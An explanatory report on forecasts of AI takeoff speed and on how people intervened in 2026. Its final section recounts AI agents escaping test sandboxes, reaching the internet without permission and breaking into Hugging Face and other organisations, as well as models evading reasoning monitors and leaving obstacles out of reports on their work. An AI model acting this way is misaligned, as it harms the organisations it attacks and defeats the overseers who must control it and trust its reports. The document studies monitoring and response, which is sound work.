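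The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, had given even odds that it would happen before 2029. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi. Now all of them think it will probably happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much.

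These forecasts are dates, but they also bear on speed. The group gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If the superhuman researcher arrived in the middle of 2027, the white-collar milestone would have to follow within six months to arrive before 2028. So the group thinks a step of that size could well take only months, though it ends at AI that beats top experts, which may be some way short of AI far beyond human ability.

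Lifland and colleagues reached their dates by several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives | What the method relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of AI progress |
| Extending self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 | Workers' own estimates |
| Extending the share of research at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Anthropic's figures for its own work |
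| Extending the gain in research speed per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 | Index scores and, for the later date, workers' estimates |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their forecasts may be too slow. The full model includes it, but its forecast became later when Lifland and colleagues also required its simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026. The rough agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several depend on estimates by Anthropic, its staff or METR's visitors. If Anthropic were unusual, or its staff had overrated how much AI helps them, several rows would be wrong together.

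### Has Christiano changed his mind?

Christiano's recent warnings are about a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own would direct what happens on Earth and people would be no more able to stop them than a private citizen is to stop the US military. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the first of three lectures given in November, Christiano (2026) called the risk high within three years and "meaningful" within 6 to 12 months. In the second lecture he spoke of material risk within 6 to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but hoped it would be much lower because they won't build it that way. He also said that he had no quantitative model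 or comparable cases to support these estimates.

Christiano gave a more direct forecast of capability in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also quotes him as putting the risk of losing control within the year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. In an earlier episode, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel had described Christiano's timelines as relatively modest, at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. Patel's description doesn't specify the milestone, so the two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, but the new one is clearly much earlier. Christiano says his most obvious mistake has been expecting slower progress, and that this was already true a year ago.

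Christiano has certainly changed his view of the date. It is harder to say whether he has also changed his view of the speed, because his admission was about progress so far, not the shape of a takeoff. Under his 2018 definition, a takeoff is slow only if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. Suppose superintelligence arrives by late 2027 and the first one-year doubling begins at the start of 2029. If output grows by about 3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 37 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028 to complete the four-year doubling in time. That is very unlikely, so this would be a fast takeoff by his definition. It would still count as slow if superintelligence took many years to affect the economy and growth rose gradually in the meantime, but that seems an odd expectation for someone who fears that such AI could soon overthrow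 governments.

He therefore seems to give a fast takeoff more weight now than he did in 2021, though he hasn't put it that way. His account of how it would happen has changed much less. He had already imagined AI research speeding up in shorter and shorter intervals, but he now offers evidence that this may be starting. In his second lecture, he argued that AI had produced more advances in mathematics during October than were made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He conceded that machine learning is messier and needs more compute, but companies are also trying much harder to automate it.

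### Slower forecasts

Other people who follow the same evidence expect a later date. After METR's report, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed down. In February 2026, nine months before that report, METR published a forecast by Thomas Kwa that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research and development in about 2032. Kwa simplified the AI Futures model to eight parameters, partly because changing a single parameter in the original could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He regards his model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, not how fast AI would improve afterwards.

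Surveys give even later dates. Sarma and colleagues cite an AI Impacts survey of thousands of published AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

The 69 years between these medians don't necessarily mean a very slow takeoff, because the second milestone depends on businesses adopting AI, and AI could far exceed human ability long before businesses had replaced every worker. The difference between two medians is also not the same as the median of the gaps that individual experts expect. Changing the wording of a question about the same milestone can also move the estimate by 10 to 15 years.

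On Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, estimates for AGI had fallen from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that this happened even for definitions that require skill with robots. But a forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't show how long the forecasters expect a takeoff to last.

Someone can also expect AI to start improving itself very soon without expecting a hard takeoff. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira debated Prakash Narayanan, an optimistic commentator on AI who expects recursive self-improvement within a year but doubts that it will be very powerful. Narayanan argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that a market with many competitors will stop any one AI from taking control of the future. He and Kokotajlo nearly agree on when self-improvement will begin but disagree on almost everything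 about what follows. Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at literally zero, which his argument doesn't support, because competition might prevent one AI from dominating the rest without making all of them safe.

### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025, examined whether people who disagree about AI risk differ over facts, predictions or values. The study used language models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to 2026. It then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

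Claims about cause and effect accounted for 40 per cent of the root disagreements, compared with the 29 per cent expected if people had disagreed about each type of claim in proportion to how much they discussed it. Forecasts accounted for 26 per cent, compared with an expected 11 per cent. Current facts accounted for 19 per cent, half the expected share, and values for 11 per cent.

The disagreement about takeoff speed is clearest between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. One of their root disagreements is whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four other disagreements follow from it. They also disagree about whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through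 the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

This supports Cotra's suspicion that speed is near the centre of the dispute, but Koçak and colleagues didn't count how many of the other disagreements stemmed from disagreement about takeoff. Their method also compares people who may have spoken years apart, and podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts. Two human reviewers found almost no problems with how the models had extracted 200 of the arguments, but that check didn't cover how the models classified disagreements.

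### How good are the forecasters?

Nobody has a record of forecasting takeoffs, because there hasn't been one. Sarma and colleagues say that even for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, too few have been resolved to show whose probabilities are reliable. Forecasters do have a record of predicting AI progress before a takeoff, and many have recently underestimated that progress. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, gave powerful AI about a 6 per cent chance of arriving by early 2027. He had also expected AI to make research 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, according to thezvi.

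The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake. In 2025 it moved its forecast dates later, largely because it expected less of a speed-up before full automation, and METR's report suggests that this revision was in the wrong direction. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4 per cent chance. They also calculate that this speed-up puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

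Such a surprise could mean that the model was wrong, that METR's estimate is too high, or both. If 4 per cent was a sensible starting point, a speed-up of at least 1.7 would become as likely as not only if METR's result were 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as with a smaller one. METR's estimate is too uncertain to be such strong evidence, since METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen only 1.3 times. But Lifland and colleagues no longer trust the model that produced the 4 per cent, and they are still trying to work out what it got wrong. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate assumes that the estimate is correct, so it can't show whether the model or the estimate is wrong.

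The recent updates are also not independent. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their single biggest source, and Christiano told Patel that it was his main update of the preceding few days. If METR later lowered its estimate, both forecasts would probably move back, although Christiano's would move less because he also relies on recent results in mathematics and computer science. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the forecasters as a small world in which, for instance, Christiano and Cotra are married to each other. It reports that even in this community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

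According to thezvi, the people who changed their minds in November were mostly catching up with what the companies had been saying for months. This is a fair criticism of anyone who had ignored the companies, but their statements described much the same internal evidence that METR went to examine. Having a different team examine another company's records would test the new dates better than more forecasts based on Anthropic's records.

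## How takeoff speed bears on human influence

People who disagree about how fast a takeoff would be often agree that a slow one would be safer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the usual reasons in an essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Safety researchers don't yet know what form very powerful AI will take, so some of their current work may be useless. In a slow takeoff they could study systems close to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times as valuable. The public would also have time to become worried, and total effort on safety might then grow by a factor of hundreds. Rival developers would have time to catch up, so one faulty AI would be less likely to determine the outcome alone.

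A hard takeoff allows almost none of this. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in six weeks, a government can use only the powers it already has, and engineers can use only the safety methods they have already tested.

### The window for intervention

The window for intervention is the time between the first usable warning and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. That point may come well before any disaster, for example when an AI has copied itself onto so many computers that nobody can shut it down. People can't use the whole window, because they need time to notice the warning, decide what to do and do it:

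usable time = length of the window − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act).

Suppose that people take 60 days to respond to a warning: 15 to notice the problem, 30 to agree on a remedy and 15 to carry it out. Suppose also that they can no longer intervene once AI is 16 times as capable as it was when the warning came. The figure of 16 is arbitrary, but it lets us compare different speeds.

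| Capability doubles every | Growth during the 60-day response | Length of the window | Usable time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 480 days | 420 days |
| 1 month | 4 times | 120 days | 60 days |
| 2 weeks | About 20 times | 56 days | None (4 days too late) |

If people need about two months to prepare a remedy after an AI system alarms them, their chance of controlling it depends on how fast it improves. If its capability doubles every four months, they will still face roughly the same system when the remedy is ready, and they will have time to try something else if it fails. If its capability doubles every two weeks, the system will by then be about twenty times as capable as the one the remedy was designed for.

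Spotting the danger one doubling earlier gains four months in the table's top row but only two weeks in the bottom one, while halving the response time gains 30 days in every row. The faster the takeoff, the more it helps to have decided in advance what to do. Shortening the response may still be hard, since some parts of it are difficult to speed up. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which covered only noticing the danger, took 11 weeks. In that time, a capability that doubled every two weeks would grow about 45-fold.

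### Why the window might close

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues argue for preparing in advance. The group of more than 20 researchers includes the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They estimate that if AI fully automated AI research and the returns to research stayed as high as they have been, software quality would first double in 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

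A 60-day response that began at the start of this process would end before the first doubling was half complete. If it began after the ninth doubling, it would finish too late for any later one, because the infinitely many remaining doublings would together take only about seven weeks. That figure isn't a literal prediction, because Chan and colleagues point out that the equations break down at such speeds, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They also averaged estimates from three branches of AI research, and for two of these the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down.

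In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), from the same month, Christiano describes a faster course. He thinks algorithms could improve more within six months of full automation than they have in the nearly ten years since the transformer was invented, though he says the evidence is very uncertain.

An explosion could also make people slower to respond. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write). If AI uses half a million tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's models. On the central estimate, a company with 2,000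 human researchers would have one for every 10,000 AI researchers. As people do less of the research, they would lose the expertise they need to find mistakes in it. Outsiders might notice even later, because companies use their newest systems internally first and the law doesn't reliably make them report it.

Decisions could also become harder. Governments, companies and courts can check one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state that feared a rival's lead might threaten to attack before the lead became decisive, which would force leaders to make decisions about AI during a military crisis.

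Acting on a decision may take longest where the remedy is physical. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, deliver and inject every dose of a vaccine. The imbalance is smaller in computer security, where attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI.

Chan and colleagues add several reasons for doubt. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Experiments and supply chains might slow down new technology even if AI were superhuman at everything. AI could also speed up safety research. They therefore conclude only that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". They want governments to make preparations now and activate them as evidence comes in. For instance, even without being sure that an explosion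 is coming, companies could start reporting how much of their research AI does, and data-centre operators could work out how to pause particular AI research jobs.

### Could one project still dominate a soft takeoff?

The usual case for a soft takeoff assumes that it would leave power spread among many actors. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputed this while granting Christiano's picture of a future something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He reasoned that if progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should be as decisive as a 30-year lead was then.

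Leads of that size are common in technology. Kokotajlo also thought that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, because they would involve much the same people and institutions as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world, even in a soft takeoff.

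He considered the objection that everyone else could form a coalition against the leader. He replied that allies would find it harder to share AI research than to organise a trade embargo, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that succeeded would also be a single dominant project, with few people in charge.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of his argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leading project has 90 secret ideas and its nearest rival gains 30 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 300 ideas a year and can catch up in less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas.

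Most of a project's progress may come from public discoveries, which help its rivals just as much. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars accelerating mainly because of a strong wind behind both of them. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time separating them shrinks dramatically. A general speed-up therefore doesn't by itself turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one. Similarly, Cotra's example of a country whose six-month lead in AI becomes a five-year lead in weapons works only if the country can keep its six-month lead.

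Even in a soft takeoff, one project could gain a decisive lead. If each project relied entirely on its own ideas, the leader would stay the same amount of time ahead, and a lead that had not been decisive could become so as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo thought that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff would probably be doing enough to gain such a lead. He also pointed out that a company needn't defeat a government in a war if it can gain control of it through lobbying and persuasion. How soft the takeoff is may therefore matter less than how much of the progress one project makes and keeps to itself.

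#### More people to persuade

If power does stay spread out, more people have to agree before they can stop anything. Suppose an agreement to slow down holds only if every developer keeps to it, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so. The agreement has an 81 per cent chance of holding with two developers, but only about 35 per cent with ten. Developers who could check on one another would do better, but they would need time to set up the checks, and a soft takeoff should provide that time.

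*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also questions whether people would use the extra time well. A society that depended on AI would be reluctant to give it up. People might check its work less as it improved, just as hardly anyone checks a calculator's arithmetic by hand. Researchers might also take each small step without examining it, whereas a single, identifiable dangerous step gets attention. For example, before testing the first nuclear bomb, physicists investigated whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and others later investigated whether experiments at the CERN particle physics laboratory could cause a catastrophe.

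The author still thinks a slow takeoff is safer overall, because engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a problem while they can fix it. But this advantage depends on competent institutions, and the table above is based on the assumption that somebody will start responding when the warning comes.

### Losing influence without an alarm

In some accounts, there is no clear warning. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, which became prominent in 2025, is that people could permanently lose their influence without any sudden jump in AI's abilities. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes how this would happen. AI replaces human labour and then makes more and more of the economic decisions. AI-generated content changes the culture, and governments come to depend on AI instead of their citizens. Each change may look sensible to whoever makes it.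 For example, a company whose AI sets prices better than its managers do has good reason to let the AI set them, and so do its competitors.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, argues that this might not disempower everybody. People who earned no wages could still own shares, and governments could tax AI systems' income and distribute it. With that money, people would still decide which films and ideas succeed. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The response concludes that the convincing versions of the hypothesis depend on either misaligned AI or power ending up with a small elite.

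Defenders reply that an AI could do what its developer wants and still contribute to disempowerment. They argue that only a much more demanding kind of alignment, in which AI acts on the considered wishes of humanity as a whole, would rule this out. The disagreement is partly about what "alignment" means.

Even if the critic is right, most people could lose their influence. Someone with no job and no shares has little to bargain with, whether or not a few executives remain in charge. The critic accepts that this is a serious risk but classifies it as concentration of power.

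The critic also suggests putting off work on gradual disempowerment, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This assumes that the point of no return is far away and that there will be plenty of usable time before it. AI may improve slowly enough for that, but the people with the most reason to object would meanwhile be losing the means to act, so the time they need to get a decision could grow.

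Jedlička makes nearly the opposite criticism, that people would fight back. In the gradual scenarios he examines, every feedback loop makes things worse, and society drifts towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks conflict and political movements could change that course, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people must still decide to walk through. People may also react to what they expect before it happens, as in a bank run, where customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social change caused by the expectation of powerful AI.

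So a soft takeoff in technology could still be a sudden event in politics. The suddenness might help if a public scare led to a decision in a week that would otherwise have taken a year, but it might do harm if fear of a rival started a race. Jedlička wants to widen the range of futures people consider and doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

### When a calm start proves little

A soft takeoff could also turn into a hard one. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes gradual progress until AI is slightly below human level in general, followed by a sudden jump once it crosses some threshold. The page quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who thinks any fast takeoff would probably happen in a world already "far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory".

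Issawiki reviews Christiano's reasons for thinking that a slow takeoff would be easier to manage, and finds that only some of them would still apply if AI transformed the world before a dangerous step. People would see the transformation before that step, and politicians would have time to respond. But safety methods that had worked on earlier systems might fail on the new one, because it could be a different kind of AI or harder to align. Rivals with older systems might also be too far behind to restrain whoever took the step first.

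Years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that none is coming. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that progress will end in a sudden, dangerous step. Suppose a quiet year is certain if no such step is coming, and 95 per cent likely if one is. After one quiet year, they should lower their estimate only to about 19 per cent. People may be reassured much more than that. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that each harmless improvement in AI would make those still worried look more like alarmists. That would slow people's decisions just before they had to decide quickly.

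### Would a hard takeoff be better if the design were right?

A slower takeoff might do harm even though it gives people more time. Sarma claims that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one if the systems had the right values. On this view, the problem with a soft takeoff is the long period of moderately clever AI, which could put people out of work or help them make weapons before it was wise enough to help anyone deal with the consequences.

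Whether this is a reason to prefer a hard takeoff depends on how sure the designers can be that they got the AI's values right. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and a soft takeoff would let people find and correct half of such mistakes. The chance of an uncorrected mistake is then 10 per cent in a hard takeoff and 5 per cent in a soft one. Anyone who prefers the hard takeoff must think a smoother transition is worth an extra 5 percentage points of risk of catastrophe. If the designers were 99.9 per cent sure, the extra risk would be 0.05 percentage points and the choice would be much closer, but nobody has a method that justifies such confidence.

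Giving an AI the right values may also not be enough to avoid conflict. Sarma himself notes that two people who each want an apple can easily agree if there are two apples, but may not if there is only one. How well an AI can satisfy everyone therefore depends on the resources it has. In a hard takeoff, people would have to settle in advance how the AI should divide those resources, because afterwards the AI would be making the decisions, even if it considered people's wishes.

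### Is preparation pointless?

Some commentators see little point in arguing about an intelligence explosion because people couldn't do much about one. Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, wrote in 1993 that if a singularity could happen, it would, since every advance in automation gives somebody an advantage and a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. In a November 2026 version of this argument, halving the pace of progress would only delay an explosion from, say, 2028 to 2030, and preventing it would take a complete halt, which nobody could enforce. On this view, safety research could not keep up once the explosion began, because by then superintelligent AI would be doing the research.

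The argument is right that slowing down is not enough by itself. If AI crosses a dangerous threshold in 2030 and nobody has used the two extra years well, the delay has achieved little. But two years is much longer than the 60-day response in the table, and people could use that time to test safety methods or shorten the response. Safety research also doesn't have to keep pace throughout an intelligence explosion if researchers can get the initial AI right.

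If developers could also halve the pace during the takeoff, capability in the bottom row of the table would double every four weeks instead of every two, and the window would grow from 56 to 112 days. A response that would have been 4 days late would finish with 52 days to spare. Companies might not slow down when speed was most valuable to them, though several delayed or paused work in 2026.

The same commentary argues, more convincingly, that even at the present steady rate, AI may become superhuman in most fields within relatively few years. Most of the dangers people associate with an explosion may therefore arise without one, which is a good reason to prepare for fast but continuous progress too.

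### Preparing for an unlikely hard takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that safety researchers should concentrate on fast takeoffs even though slow ones may be more probable. In a slow takeoff, many others will join the work later, so one more researcher today makes little difference, whereas a fast takeoff may leave time for little beyond the work being done today.

To see how strong this argument can be, suppose that the benefit of safety work rises with the logarithm of the total, so that each doubling of the work helps equally. Suppose also that, without any extra effort, people will have done 1 unit of work by the critical moment in a fast takeoff and 100 units in a slow one. Adding a unit today doubles the total in the fast case, a gain of 0.69, but adds only 1 per cent in the slow case, a gain of about 0.01. If a fast takeoff has a probability of only 5 per cent, the expected gains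 are 0.05 × 0.69 = 0.035 from the fast case and 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 from the slow one. Work aimed at fast takeoffs is still more than three times as valuable, and would remain more valuable until their probability fell to about 1.4 per cent.

The result depends on the hundredfold increase in effort. If people became complacent during a slow takeoff, a concern raised in *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, the total in the slow case might reach only 5 units. One more unit would then bring a gain of 0.18, and if the probability of a fast takeoff were still 5 per cent, work on slow takeoffs would be about five times as valuable as work on fast ones. The calculation also assumes that work on either case is equally likely to be useful, but researchers preparing for a fast takeoff have to guess what the AI will be like.

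Cotton-Barratt and Ord make an exception for people choosing a strategy for the whole field, who shouldn't assume a fast takeoff because their choices may affect how fast it is. One example is AI modelled on the brain, which might be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design. That would be bad in a fast takeoff. But if it were also harder for the AI to understand itself, it might improve itself more slowly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely.

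Governments can weigh the downsides of a measure against the harm it would prevent. In his September statement, Christiano put the overall risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three, while warning that he had no precise model behind the numbers. If a preparation would remove half of a 4 per cent risk, it is worth having as long as its downsides amount to less than 2 per cent of the harm. When the harm is a permanent loss of control, a reporting rule or an emergency plan easily meets that test. A long halt to research is harder to justify, because it would delay new medicines and might let a less careful developer take the lead.

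The time a measure takes to set up matters as much as its price. A reporting system that takes 18 months to build is useless in a two-month takeoff unless work starts well over a year before the first warning, when the evidence will be weak and most people will still think the system unnecessary, often correctly. If a dangerous takeoff has a 4 per cent chance of beginning in any given year, a government that renews its preparations annually should expect not to need them in about 24 years out of 25, but that does not mean it was wrong to prepare.

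## How people intervened in AI development in 2026

Preparations help only if someone notices the warning and acts on it. One of Hanson's conditions was that the owners of a dangerous AI would fail to notice it in time, and for years people could only guess how likely that was. In 2026, AI systems got out of their test environments more than once, and the companies published enough dates to show how quickly they noticed and what they did next. Many of the people who had to notice these incidents would also have to notice a takeoff, although none of the incidents was one.

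### From the first sign to the response

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to and their test environment should have had no internet access. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

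| Date | Event | Days since the first unauthorised internet access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | 0 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service | 40 |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents get back online | 43 |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 46–48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the attack publicly | 51 |
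| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits this publicly | 56 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces changes to how it trains models | 84 |

The longest delay came after a team at OpenAI observed, in late May, an agent communicating without permission and several cases of forbidden internet access. The people who handled the July security incident didn't know how significant those observations were. They treated the incident as a problem with one service, repaired it in three days and let the tests resume. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

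Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had caught and contained an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent" and reported it to the police without knowing whose agent it was. This is mildly reassuring about AI that attacks other people's computers, because the victims have their own ways of detecting it. But if an AI were rapidly improving inside a company's research cluster, there might be no victim to notice and report it.

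OpenAI made its first changes within hours or days, though the public waited four weeks for an account of them. It began stopping the tests on 19 July, the day of the alert, and soon paused other research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It announced new training measures 29 days after the attack was traced.

Governments and other victims sometimes waited much longer to learn of an incident. In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, an AI gained access on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days later. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. By late October, OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' past activity and had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised behaviour,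 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The true average delay is probably longer, because these figures include only incidents that somebody eventually discovered.

#### An hour instead of eight weeks

OpenAI already had a monitoring system that might have caught the agents earlier. It used other AI systems to read the written reasoning of OpenAI's models and flag bad behaviour. OpenAI applied it to many training runs and to most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not to the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident, so this isn't an independent test.

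OpenAI has since extended the monitoring and set a time limit for responding. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The response should take about an hour, compared with the 55 days from the first unauthorised access to the discovery of who had attacked Hugging Face. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the activity it monitors. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

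This is an improvement, but the hour starts only when a monitor notices something. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring, according to its system card (the safety report OpenAI released with the model). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which discusses the card, thezvi accepts that monitors can still catch particular escape attempts when they see a model's actions as well as its reasoning, but doubts that this will last.

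### What the companies stopped

OpenAI stopped more of its work than any other company whose pauses are public.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The run restarted, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold |
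| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Training resumed without internet access |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued during the first pause, as did other research and product work. OpenAI's announcement on 18 August described the two-week pause in the past tense, so outsiders apparently heard about it only after it had ended. Anthropic similarly disclosed in a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

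In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI reacted much faster. It dates the incident to 20 September, and its 11-day pause in model training must have begun at about the same time. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, which led to repairs and tighter restrictions. OpenAI added that the agents hadn't found an easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors.

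The pause did more than generate publicity, because it exposed serious faults while the company could still repair them. It is less clear whether the repairs were sufficient. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several further weaknesses found in a pilot review, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Training had already resumed three weeks earlier.

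#### The release that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company scrapping a product because of how it behaved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Its replacement arrived about seven weeks later.

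In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most measures of alignment as GPT-6 Astra, the model the company was already selling, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results harder to trust. It may still be much better than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, since the published comparison is only with GPT-6 Astra.

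#### Who decides that a model is safe enough?

OpenAI had earlier slowed the release of the original Astra, saying on 7 August that the model might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model over such concerns. A White House official said OpenAI had told the government voluntarily. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but had weakened that promise in February.

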